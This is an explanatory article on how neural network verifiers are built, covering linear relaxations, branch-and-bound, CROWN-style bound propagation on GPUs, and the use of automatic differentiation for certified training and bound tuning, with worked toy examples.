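# GPUs, automatic differentiation and the design of neural network verifiers

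## What is a neural network verifier, and what changed in how verifiers are built?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. Testing cannot prove such a property because it covers only finitely many inputs, and a network that passes on two nearby inputs can still fail on one between them. The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose prototype used 45 small networks to advise the aircraft when to turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that an earlier way of certifying the system, simulating 1.5 million encounters, could not rule out a faulty advisory somewhere in the networks' continuous input space.

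### The problem

Let f be the network and C the input region. The verifier has to settle whether

f(x) > 0 for every x in C.

Here f returns a single number, but most networks return several, so their outputs must first be combined into single numbers. Take a network that reads handwritten digits, and an image x₀ that it correctly labels as a 7. The network computes ten scores, one per digit, and picks the highest. Robustness at x₀ means that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most some small ε. So C is the set of images x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε in every pixel, and the verifier has to prove that score₇(x) − score₁(x) > 0 on C, and likewise for the other eight digits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, describes an image benchmark where ε runs from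 1/255 to 8/255, which is one to eight brightness steps of an 8-bit image.

The subtraction is linear, so it can be merged into the network's last layer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) extends this trick to any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs by replacing each OR with a maximum and each AND with a minimum. The sign of the minimum of f over C then decides every such problem.

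### Why exact answers are expensive

The networks in this literature mostly alternate linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer computes z = Wa + b from the previous layer's values a. Each neuron then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU has two linear pieces, 0 for negative inputs and z for positive ones. A neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout C, because only one piece then applies. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to account for both pieces.

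If every neuron were stable, f would be a linear function on C, and its minimum over a box would be at the corner determined by the signs of its coefficients. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of linear pieces. Minimizing f for one combination is a linear program (LP), the minimization of a linear function under linear constraints, which solvers can do quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, LPs to solve.

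Nobody expects a shortcut that always works, because the problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues proved this by turning 3-SAT, a classic hard puzzle, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT one has a list of clauses, each made of three true/false variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let an input of 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". Then a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with literals q₁, q₂, q₃:

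1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all. A program that could always decide quickly whether the network reaches that value would also solve 3-SAT quickly. (The full proof needs extra neurons to force the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, later repaired some flaws in the argument and showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for every input region that contains an open set, however simple, so the difficulty lies in the ReLU layer itself.

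These are worst-case results, and real instances can be much easier. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that once their program had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs to one linear piece, the rest became stable.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the minimum of f. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the property may be false or the bound may be loose, so the verifier returns "unknown".

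Both definitions assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, which few of these programs use. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier, Reluplex, in floating point and checked the accumulated rounding error, but acknowledged that these checks did not guarantee soundness.

### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

Lower bounds usually come from a linear relaxation, which replaces a nonlinear function with linear upper and lower bounds that enclose it. Suppose an unstable neuron has input z and output a = max(0, z), and that z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the ReLU with three constraints:

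a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two follow the ReLU's two linear pieces, and the third is the straight line joining the ends of its graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, with the ReLU's graph forming two of its sides. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that this is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. The triangle's area is |l|u/2, so tighter bounds on z make it smaller.

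Applied to the whole network, this gives a linear program: minimize f subject to

- x in C, and z = Wa + b at every layer;
- a = z for neurons with l ≥ 0, and a = 0 for neurons with u ≤ 0;
- the three triangle constraints for every unstable neuron.

The linear program allows every combination of values that the real network can produce and some that it cannot, so its minimum never exceeds the true one and the method is sound. It needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, for every neuron beforehand. Interval arithmetic gives rough bounds by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. Ehlers then tightens them by solving two more linear programs per neuron. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, and Salman and colleagues remark that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

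A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how the triangle constraints tighten bounds. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, with sum s. Two hidden neurons compute a₁ = max(0, s) and a₂ = max(0, −s), the output is y = −a₁ − a₂, and the task is to prove y > −5. The property is true because y = −|s|, which never falls below −4. Interval arithmetic bounds s between −4 and 4 and each neuron between 0 and 4, which gives y ≥ −8. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both neurons to reach 4 at once. The triangle constraints give a₁ ≤ (s + 4)/2 and a₂ ≤ (−s + 4)/2. These add up to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 4, so the linear program can prove that y ≥ −4 and therefore that y > −5.

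On larger networks, the triangle leaves a substantial gap between the perturbations it can certify as harmless and those that attacks show to be harmful. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this neuron-by-neuron kind exactly on image classifiers. The smallest harmful perturbation that an attack could find was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest that earlier, faster bounds could certify, and the best relaxation certified only slightly larger perturbations than those bounds did.

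### Branch-and-bound

A verifier closes the gap by splitting the problem. Branch-and-bound keeps a list of subdomains, which at the start contains only C, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a subdomain from the list and compute a lower bound on f over it.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subdomain, since the property holds there.
3. Otherwise look for a counterexample inside it. If one turns up, stop: the property is false.
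4. Otherwise split the subdomain in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. A split can halve the input box along one coordinate, or it can treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases for an unstable neuron, which is linear in each case. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Ehlers's, are versions of this loop. Another method gives each unstable neuron a 0-or-1 variable and leaves the branching to a general solver for mixed integer programs (MIPs), which are linear programs with some integer variables.

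When linear programs compute the bounds, the loop is complete, because after enough splits no unstable neurons remain and the bound is exact. The loop may not be complete with other bounding methods. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Fast and Complete* that neuron splits can contradict one another and leave a subdomain with no inputs in it. An LP solver detects this automatically, but a method that uses less compute may miss it and can then fail to discard the subdomain.

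Branch-and-bound can also verify the toy network using only interval arithmetic. Halving the square of inputs along x₁ improves the bound from −8 to −6, which is still too weak. Halving again along x₂ gives four quadrants. Where the inputs share a sign, one hidden neuron is always 0 and the other is at most 4; where the signs differ, each neuron is at most 2. Either way, y ≥ −4. Seven rounds of simple arithmetic therefore replace one linear program. Much of verifier design concerns this trade-off between the quality of bounds and the number computed, and the best balance depends on the machine.

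### GPUs, tensor libraries and automatic differentiation

Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing 3D scenes. In 2006 the chipmaker NVIDIA opened them to general computation with a platform called CUDA, according to the *Introduction* to its programming guide. A GPU program often starts millions of threads at once, and the hardware runs them in groups of 32, called warps, which apply the same instruction to different data. This works well for large regular arrays where every element needs the same arithmetic, as in matrix multiplication. Branching code is a poor fit because, as NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024) explains, a warp whose threads take different sides of an "if" executes every branch path, leaving part of its capacity idle each time. Irregular memory access is also slower, since the chip can fetch data together when neighboring threads read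 neighboring addresses but needs many separate fetches when the addresses are scattered.

A tensor library is software, such as PyTorch or JAX, that runs operations on multi-dimensional arrays on a CPU or a GPU. When a programmer writes code to multiply two arrays, the library picks a routine that specialists have already tuned for the chip, so the same code can run on either kind of processor. The library also makes batching easy. To process a thousand subdomains at once, the programmer adds a dimension of length 1,000 to the arrays and calls the operation once, which gives a GPU the large, uniform workload it needs.

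Automatic differentiation computes the exact derivatives of a program by applying the chain rule to its recorded operations. In reverse mode, the software runs the program and records each operation, then works backward from the result, computing how much a small change in each intermediate value would change the result. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input and takes as much computation as a few runs of the program, however many inputs there are. Estimating the derivatives by changing one input at a time would take a separate run for each input. Tensor libraries include automatic differentiation because training a network means adjusting millions of weights to reduce the error. A verifier can use it to adjust the free parameters of a relaxation and raise the lower bound.

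### From Reluplex to GPU bound propagation

In 2017 Reluplex combined case splits with the simplex method, a standard LP algorithm, on top of a CPU solver. Proving one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks took it about four and a half days of computing in total. In 2020 Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs with bound propagation, which passes intervals or linear bounds through the network layer by layer, and ran it on a GPU about 30 times faster than a basic LP-based version. A year later Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, reported speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over LP-based branch-and-bound, and their verifier, α,β-CROWN, won that year's competition. It won again in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, 10 of the 13 tools that year ran on a machine with a GPU, though an equally priced one offered twice as many CPU cores. (One of the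 ten, NNV, used the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees.)

The change may have come from a better algorithm, better hardware or better software. Bound propagation does far less work per subdomain than an LP solver, so it might have won on any machine. If so, it should beat LP-based verifiers even when both run on CPUs. If the hardware was responsible, bound propagation should gain most of its speed when moved from a CPU to a GPU. The strong form of the hardware explanation is that bound propagation won a "hardware lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for an idea that succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. The software explanation is that PyTorch included tuned GPU routines, batching and gradients that the few researchers building verifiers would otherwise have had to write themselves. The thousandfold speedup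 is not enough to decide between these explanations, because Wang and colleagues compared verifiers that differed in algorithm, chip and software.

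## How does bound propagation turn into batched tensor operations?

Interval arithmetic was too loose for the toy network above because it ignored the connection between the two neurons. A tighter method keeps each bound as a linear function so that terms in s can cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the standard method of this kind. DeepPoly is essentially the same analysis, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the two as equivalent.

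CROWN works from the output back to the input. At every stage it has an inequality of the form

f(x) ≥ A·v + c,

where v is the vector of values at some layer, A is a row of coefficients and c is a constant. The method rewrites this inequality in terms of earlier and earlier layers until v is the input x.

### The backward pass

1. Start at the output with c = 0 and with the property's own coefficients in A. For score₇ − score₁, A has a 1 in the column for the digit 7, a −1 in the column for the digit 1, and zeros elsewhere.

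2. Go back through a linear layer z = Wa + b by substituting for z. Since A·z + c = (AW)·a + (A·b + c), the constant becomes c + A·b and the row becomes AW. Nothing is lost in this step.

3. Go back through a ReLU layer a = max(0, z) by replacing each neuron with a line, d·z + t. The table below gives the slope d and the intercept t. Add A_j·t_j to c for every neuron j, then multiply A_j by d_j.

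4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input is left. The result is a linear function with f(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in the region.

5. Minimize that linear function over the region.

| Neuron j | Slope d | Intercept t |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 (stable) | 1 | 0 |
| u ≤ 0 (stable) | 0 | 0 |
| unstable, A_j ≥ 0 | α | 0 |
| unstable, A_j < 0 | u/(u − l) | −ul/(u − l) |

The last two rows come from the two lines that enclose an unstable ReLU:

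αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

A valid lower bound on the sum uses the lower line for a_j when its coefficient A_j is positive, since a smaller a_j then makes the sum smaller, and the upper line when A_j is negative, since a larger a_j then does. The triangle relaxation has the same upper line but two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. A linear program can use both edges at once, whereas the backward pass must use a single lower line through the origin.

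Step 5 needs no solver when the region is a box, because the signs of the coefficients pick out the corner with the minimum. If coordinate j runs from p_j to q_j, the bound is

c + Σ_j min(A_j·p_j, A_j·q_j).

Over the box |x − x₀| ≤ ε, the minimum of the linear bound A·x + c is A·x₀ + c − ε·Σ_j |A_j|. For other input regions, only this last minimization step changes. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) used a small dynamic program for this step when verifying text classifiers against the replacement of up to six words by synonyms.

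On the toy network, y = −a₁ − a₂. Both coefficients are −1, so the pass replaces a₁ and a₂ with their upper lines, which gives y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (−s + 4)/2 = −4. The s terms cancel, and the pass reaches the same bound as the linear program with a few multiplications.

### An example where the pass fails

The pass does not always do so well. Take

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2.5

with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1, and try to prove f > 0. The property is true. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second at most 2, so f never falls below 0.5, and it equals 0.5 at the corner (1, −1).

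The inputs to the two neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and the upper line for each is z/2 + 1. The first neuron has coefficient +1 and gets the lower line αz₁. The second has coefficient −1 and gets the upper line. Therefore

f(x) ≥ αz₁ − (z₂/2 + 1) + 2.5 = (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ + 1.5.

With α = 1 this is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5. Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at (−1, −1). The bound there is −0.5, so the verifier must return "unknown". The true value of f at that corner is 2.5. The lower line gives −2 for the first ReLU and the upper line gives 1 for the second, but both ReLUs output 0 there. These two errors account for the gap of 3.

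Zhang and colleagues choose the slope α that leaves the least area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, so the best slope is 1 when u > |l| and 0 when u < |l|. On their larger test networks, this rule certified perturbations up to 26% larger than an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. In the example, u = |l|, so every slope leaves the same area. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 in a tie, and the proof fails. The formula in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis* sets α to 0, which gives −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5, with a minimum of 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

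So a small area at each neuron is only a rough guide to a good bound at the output. Plain interval arithmetic proves this property even though the α = 1 pass does not, since the argument that f never falls below 0.5 used only ranges. Xu and colleagues point out that slope 0 guarantees linear bounds at least as good as intervals, a guarantee that slope 1 lacks. Later verifiers treat α as a parameter to tune.

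### The same route as backpropagation

Backpropagation is reverse-mode differentiation applied to a neural network. For a network with L linear layers, the gradient of f at a point x is

W_L · D_{L−1} · W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ · W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of ReLU derivatives: 1 for a neuron with positive input, 0 for one with negative input. The final coefficient row in CROWN is the same product, with the slopes d from the table in place of the derivatives. Programmers usually store gradients as columns, and then each step multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, in training and in CROWN alike. If every neuron is stable, the slopes are the derivatives, so A is the gradient of f and the bound is exact.

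In the example, both neurons are positive at the point (0.5, 0), and backpropagation gives

(1, −1) · W₁ = (0, 2), where W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

CROWN with α = 1 first halves the second coefficient, because the upper line has slope ½, and then multiplies by W₁ to get (1, −½) · W₁ = (0.5, 1.5).

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, found this resemblance by a different route. They began with the triangle linear program but thought it impractical to solve one with a variable for every activation in a deep network. Every minimization linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on the first one's minimum. Wong and Kolter found that the dual for a ReLU network is a network "almost identical to the backpropagation network", with one free variable for each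 unstable neuron. A single backward pass through it gives a valid bound for any permitted setting of those variables. Salman and colleagues later showed that CROWN computes the same bound and that its slopes α correspond to the free variables.

Backpropagation evaluates the network at one point and records which neurons are positive, whereas CROWN's backward pass needs bounds l and u on every neuron over the whole region before it can begin. Computing those bounds takes most of the computation. CROWN's slopes also depend on the signs of the coefficients arriving from later layers, so lower and upper bounds on the same quantity need separate coefficients. CROWN must also propagate a constant term, which a gradient does not have.

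Working backward saves computation in both bound propagation and automatic differentiation when a network has fewer outputs than inputs. A forward pass that expresses every neuron as a linear function of the input x needs one coefficient per input for each neuron, which is 3,072 for the small color images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The backward pass needs one coefficient per output property for each neuron, and a ten-class image classifier has only nine such properties.

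The analogy also holds when one layer feeds several later ones, as in the many image networks that have skip connections. Backpropagation adds up the gradients that return along the different paths, and CROWN does the same with its coefficients. It can process a layer only after adding the coefficients from every path. Luna, a C++ program by LeCates and Wu, keeps a count of unfinished paths for each layer and processes the layer when the count reaches zero.

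### Adding properties and subdomains

So far A has been a single row. To bound m properties together, stack their rows into a matrix. For the digit classifier this matrix has nine rows, each comparing the score for 7 with one other score. To bound K subdomains together as well, stack K such matrices. At a layer with n neurons, preceded by a layer with n′, the arrays have these shapes:

| Array | Shape |
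|---|---|
| Coefficients A | K × m × n |
| Constants c | K × m |
| Neuron bounds l and u | K × n each |
| Slopes d and intercepts t | K × m × n each |
| Weights W | n × n′ |
| Low and high ends of the input boxes | K × (number of inputs) each |
| Final lower bounds | K × m |

The weights have no K dimension because every subdomain uses the same network. Propagating backward through a linear layer therefore multiplies K·m rows of length n by one shared n × n′ matrix. With K = 400 subdomains and m = 9 properties, this is a single matrix product with 3,600 rows.

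The ReLU step looks less suitable, since the table of slopes is a list of cases and GPUs handle branching badly. But a program can compute it without any "if". Let l⁻ = min(l, 0) and u⁺ = max(u, 0). Then the formula

s = u⁺/(u⁺ − l⁻)

gives the upper slope for every neuron: 1 if l ≥ 0, 0 if u ≤ 0, and u/(u − l) if the neuron is unstable. (The code has to guard against dividing zero by zero.) The upper intercept is −l⁻·s, which is zero for stable neurons. Next, separate A into its positive part A⁺ = max(A, 0) and its negative part A⁻ = min(A, 0). The update is then

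new A = A⁺·(lower slope) + A⁻·s,  new c = c + Σ A⁻·(−l⁻·s).

The lower slope is α for unstable neurons and s for stable ones. Every entry of every array goes through the same multiplications and additions, so subdomains differ only in the values stored in the arrays. The same code works for other activation functions, given their slopes and intercepts. Zhang and colleagues did this for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, with about 20% more computing time than for ReLU.

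Splitting a neuron fits into this scheme with almost no effort. To create the subdomain z ≥ 0, the verifier writes 0 into that neuron's entry of l. For z < 0 it writes 0 into the entry of u. Here is the example again with α = 1, first on the whole box and then after a split on the second neuron:

| Subdomain | Coefficients on (z₁, z₂) | Coefficients on (x₁, x₂) | Constant | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
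| whole box | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| z₂ ≥ 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| z₂ < 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Both halves now have positive bounds, so the property holds. A verifier would compute the last two rows in one batched pass with K = 2. A batch can also combine subdomains with different split neurons and from different depths of the search, because their arrays have the same shape.

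In the subdomain z₂ ≥ 0, the final step still minimizes over the whole box, including points where z₂ is negative. That didn't affect the result here, but it can make bounds looser, and a plain pass can therefore fail to detect when a subdomain's splits contradict one another. Extra multipliers, called β, bring the split conditions back into the calculation.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 subdomains on the smallest of their three test networks and 200 on the other two. They note that earlier branch-and-bound verifiers split one subdomain per step. A verifier that computes K bounds in a batch can split K/2 subdomains at once, or expand one subdomain into a tree log₂K levels deep. This makes the search up to K times faster, but only if the GPU can process the full batch in about the time it takes to process one subdomain and the extra splits are useful.

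The scheme does not depend on f being a neural network. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) applies it to general optimization problems with nonlinear constraints. Its program treats the objective and the m constraints as outputs of one graph and bounds every output over K boxes. The coefficients have shape K × (m + 1) × n, where n is the number of input variables.

### What a pass costs

For a network with 1,000 inputs and six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, evaluating one input takes about 6 million multiplications, one for each weight. A backward pass takes the same number for each property, so nine properties need about 54 million per subdomain. The ReLU steps add little, at a few operations per coefficient. Memory use is also modest because a pass that does not record gradients needs only the coefficients of the current layer and the next. At four bytes per number, nine rows of 1,000 coefficients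 take 36 kilobytes, or about 14 megabytes for a batch of 400 subdomains.

The bounds l and u of the hidden neurons take far more computation. CROWN gets them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were an output and running a backward pass from there. The pass for a hidden layer starts from an identity matrix, with one row per neuron, instead of the property rows. For the sixth hidden layer of this network, the pass multiplies a 1,000 × 1,000 coefficient matrix by five weight matrices, at a billion multiplications each. All six layers together need 15 such products, and computing separate lower and upper bounds doubles the total to 30 billion multiplications, more than 500 times as many as in the final pass. The lower-bound coefficients for one layer take 4 megabytes per subdomain, or 1.6 gigabytes for a batch of 400, and the upper-bound coefficients take as much again.

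For L layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total number of operations on the order of L²n³. This is the product of about L·n neurons to bound and up to L·n² operations per pass.

Verifiers have several ways to avoid part of this work:

- Interval arithmetic is exact for the first hidden layer when the region is a box, so that layer needs no backward pass.
- If interval arithmetic already shows a neuron to be stable, a tighter range would not change its slope. Luna runs the extra passes only for neurons that remain unstable.
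- Interval arithmetic can supply all the hidden bounds, which brings the cost back to one final pass. Xu and colleagues use this shortcut when training networks to be verifiable, where speed matters most, but the looser ranges give looser relaxations.
- Bounds for a region stay valid in all its subdomains, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them, again at some cost in tightness.

A linear program for the same subdomain has at least one variable per activation. The three CIFAR-10 networks in *Fast and Complete* have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs, so each subdomain's program has thousands of variables and even more constraints. LP-based verifiers commonly use bound propagation to compute the l and u in these programs. *Fast and Complete* keeps linear programs as a fallback for when the search stalls. Its code solves them one at a time or spreads them over several CPU cores.

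Run times on this family of networks give a rough idea of the difference. Wang and colleagues list average times and average numbers of branches for an LP-based verifier, BaBSR, and for their own GPU verifier using BaBSR's splitting rule. Dividing one average by the other gives the time per branch:

| Network | LP-based, per branch | Batched bound propagation, per branch | Ratio of average total times |
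|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.3 seconds | 0.44 milliseconds | 10 |
| Wide | 3.5 seconds | 0.54 milliseconds | 24 |
| Deep | 6.9 seconds | 30 milliseconds | 450 |

On the Base network, the GPU verifier took about 5,000 times less time per branch than the LP-based verifier, but its average run was only about ten times faster. This is partly because it went through about 500 times as many branches, and partly because the one-hour time limit cut off the LP-based verifier on 36% of the properties, so its average time understates how long it would have taken to finish. On the Deep network, the GPU verifier used only about 205 branches on average, fewer than the LP-based verifier, so start-up time and half-empty batches probably explain much of the higher time per branch.

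These figures are not a clean measure of the algorithm, because the chips and software differed, the LP-based times come from experiments by that verifier's own authors, and the GPU verifier also spent several gradient steps on each batch. The operation count does show that a backward pass takes about as much computation as backpropagation and consists of the same matrix products. It would take little computation on a CPU as well.

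## What does automatic differentiation add?

A backward pass consists of multiplications, additions and minimums, so a tensor library can differentiate the resulting bound automatically. Researchers can use derivatives with respect to the weights to train a network to have good bounds, and derivatives with respect to the relaxation's free parameters to improve the bound on a network whose weights stay fixed. Training came first, and it produced much of the code that later verifiers built on.

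### Training a network against its own bounds

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples. Robust training minimizes the average worst-case loss, which for an example x₀ is the largest loss anywhere in the box |x − x₀| ≤ ε. Finding that maximum exactly is as hard as verification. One substitute is to search for a bad input with a few gradient steps and train on it. But the search can miss the worst input, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that minimizing a lower bound gives no guarantee of robustness. A verifier gives an upper bound, which the true worst-case loss cannot exceed, so training can lower that bound instead.

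For the digit classifier, suppose the verifier has computed a lower bound m_j on score₇ − score_j for each of the nine other digits. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins and falls as any of them grows. Putting the lower bounds in place of the margins therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j)).

To reduce this by gradient descent, the training program needs the derivative of every m_j with respect to every weight. The weights affect m_j directly, through the matrix products of the backward pass, and indirectly, through the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons. Wong and Kolter observed in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that all these steps are differentiable, so a standard "autodiff toolkit" can handle the whole calculation. Verification code began to appear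 in two such toolkits, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

With ordinary training, Wong and Kolter's network for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) had a test error of 1.07%, but their bound could not certify any image at ε = 0.1. After robust training, the test error was 1.80%, and the bound proved that no perturbation of that size could raise it above 5.82%. Robust training took about five hours on one GPU and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

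Another group reached the same idea from program analysis. Abstract interpretation is a theory for approximating infinite sets of program behaviors with finite descriptions, such as intervals. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) credits Mirman and colleagues with a differentiable version in 2018, in a system called DiffAI, and extends it to train a 34-layer image network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains why training helps. Anyone can rewrite a network so that the analysis becomes too imprecise for the proof to succeed. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends on both the network and the property, and training can produce networks that suit the analysis.

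The bounds used in training did not have to be tight. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used plain interval arithmetic, which stores a midpoint μ and a radius r for each neuron. A linear layer turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, so bounding the network takes about as long as two ordinary evaluations. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, they cut the best provable error from 19.32% to 8.05%, beating methods with tighter relaxations. Training adapted the networks until the loose bounds became fairly tight, though it was unstable unless ε started at zero and grew slowly. Gowal and colleagues used these differentiable bounds for training, but still measured the final provable error with a general-purpose commercial MIP solver, which they ran for up to ten minutes on each test image.

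A network trained with one kind of bound can be hard to verify with another. Zhang and colleagues checked an interval-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and got a provable error of 10.68% with intervals but 65.26% with CROWN, which is usually the tighter method. Their training method, CROWN-IBP, computes the hidden bounds with a fast interval pass and runs CROWN's backward pass only from the output. Mixing the two kinds of bound reduced the provable error to 7.02%. For these experiments, they wrote a GPU version of CROWN that supported convolutional networks.

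Huan Zhang, the first author of that work, later co-wrote both *Fast and Complete* and *Beta-CROWN*. *Fast and Complete* computes its gradients with auto_LiRPA, the PyTorch library from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis*, which had also used it for training. So CROWN was already differentiable and running on GPUs, largely for training, before Xu and colleagues built a complete verifier on it.

### Tuning the slopes

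The two-input example from the previous section was

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2.5,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its backward pass gave f(x) ≥ (α − ½)x₁ + (α + ½)x₂ + 1.5, where α is the slope of the lower line for the first ReLU. Minimizing over the box gives a bound that depends only on α:

g(α) = 1.5 − |α − ½| − |α + ½|.

For α between 0.5 and 1 this equals 1.5 − 2α. At α = 1 the bound is −0.5, too low to prove f > 0, and its gradient is −2. One step of gradient ascent with step size 0.25 moves α to 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5. The bound there is 0.5, which proves f > 0 and equals the true minimum of f.

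The gradient of the linear bound with respect to the slope α is negative because α multiplies z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and z₁ is −2 at the corner (−1, −1), where the bound reaches its minimum. Lowering α therefore raises the bound at that corner.

α-CROWN applies this to every unstable neuron at once:

1. Choose starting slopes with a rule such as the area rule.
2. Run the backward pass and compute the bound.
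3. Differentiate the bound with respect to all the slopes in one reverse-mode pass.
4. Take a step uphill and clip every slope back to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat until the bound is positive, stops improving or has used up its steps.

Xu and colleagues take up to 100 gradient steps on the original problem and up to 10 on each later batch of subdomains. Reverse-mode differentiation keeps the compute for each step manageable, even with thousands of slopes.

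Tuning would still be needed with a better fixed rule. Slopes 0 and ½ also prove the first example, but neither proves that max(0, z) − z + 0.5 is positive for z between −2 and 2. This function never falls below 0.5, but its computed lower bound is 0.5 − 2(1 − α), which is positive only if α is above 0.75. The first example needs α below 0.75. The neuron has the same range in both cases, so no rule that looks only at l and u can choose a slope that proves both properties. The right slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, and the gradient carries that information back.

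In 2017, Wong and Kolter had the same free variables and an automatic differentiation toolkit that could have tuned them. Instead, they fixed each variable at u/(u − l), which makes the whole backward pass linear, and used gradients only to train the network.

### Adding the split conditions

Even with tuned slopes, the final step still minimizes over the whole box after a split. If we split the first ReLU of the example and take the side where z₁ ≥ 0, the ReLU becomes linear with slope 1, so there is no α left to tune. The backward pass gives 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5, whose minimum over the box is −0.5, the same as before the split. That minimum is at (−1, −1), where z₁ = −2, so the point is outside the subdomain.

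β-CROWN brings the split condition back with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a constraint into a term in the function being minimized. Let h(x) be the linear lower bound and C the box. The verifier wants the minimum of h over those points of C where z ≥ 0. Choose any number β ≥ 0. At these points βz is never negative, so h − βz is never greater than h. Hence

min of h over C with z ≥ 0
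≥ min of h − βz over C with z ≥ 0
≥ min of h − βz over all of C.

The last step holds because a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The final expression has no split condition, so the verifier can again directly identify the corner of the box that gives the minimum. The term −βz replaces the condition by raising the function where z is negative, outside the subdomain. For the other side of the split, z < 0, the term is +βz.

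In the example, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) gives

(0.5 − β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂ + 1.5,

with the lower bound 1.5 − |0.5 − β| − |1.5 − β|.

| β | Lower bound on the side z₁ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 |

The gradient at β = 0 is 2, so one step of size 0.25 reaches β = 0.5, which proves the property on this side. On the side where z₁ < 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and the bound is 0.5 without a multiplier.

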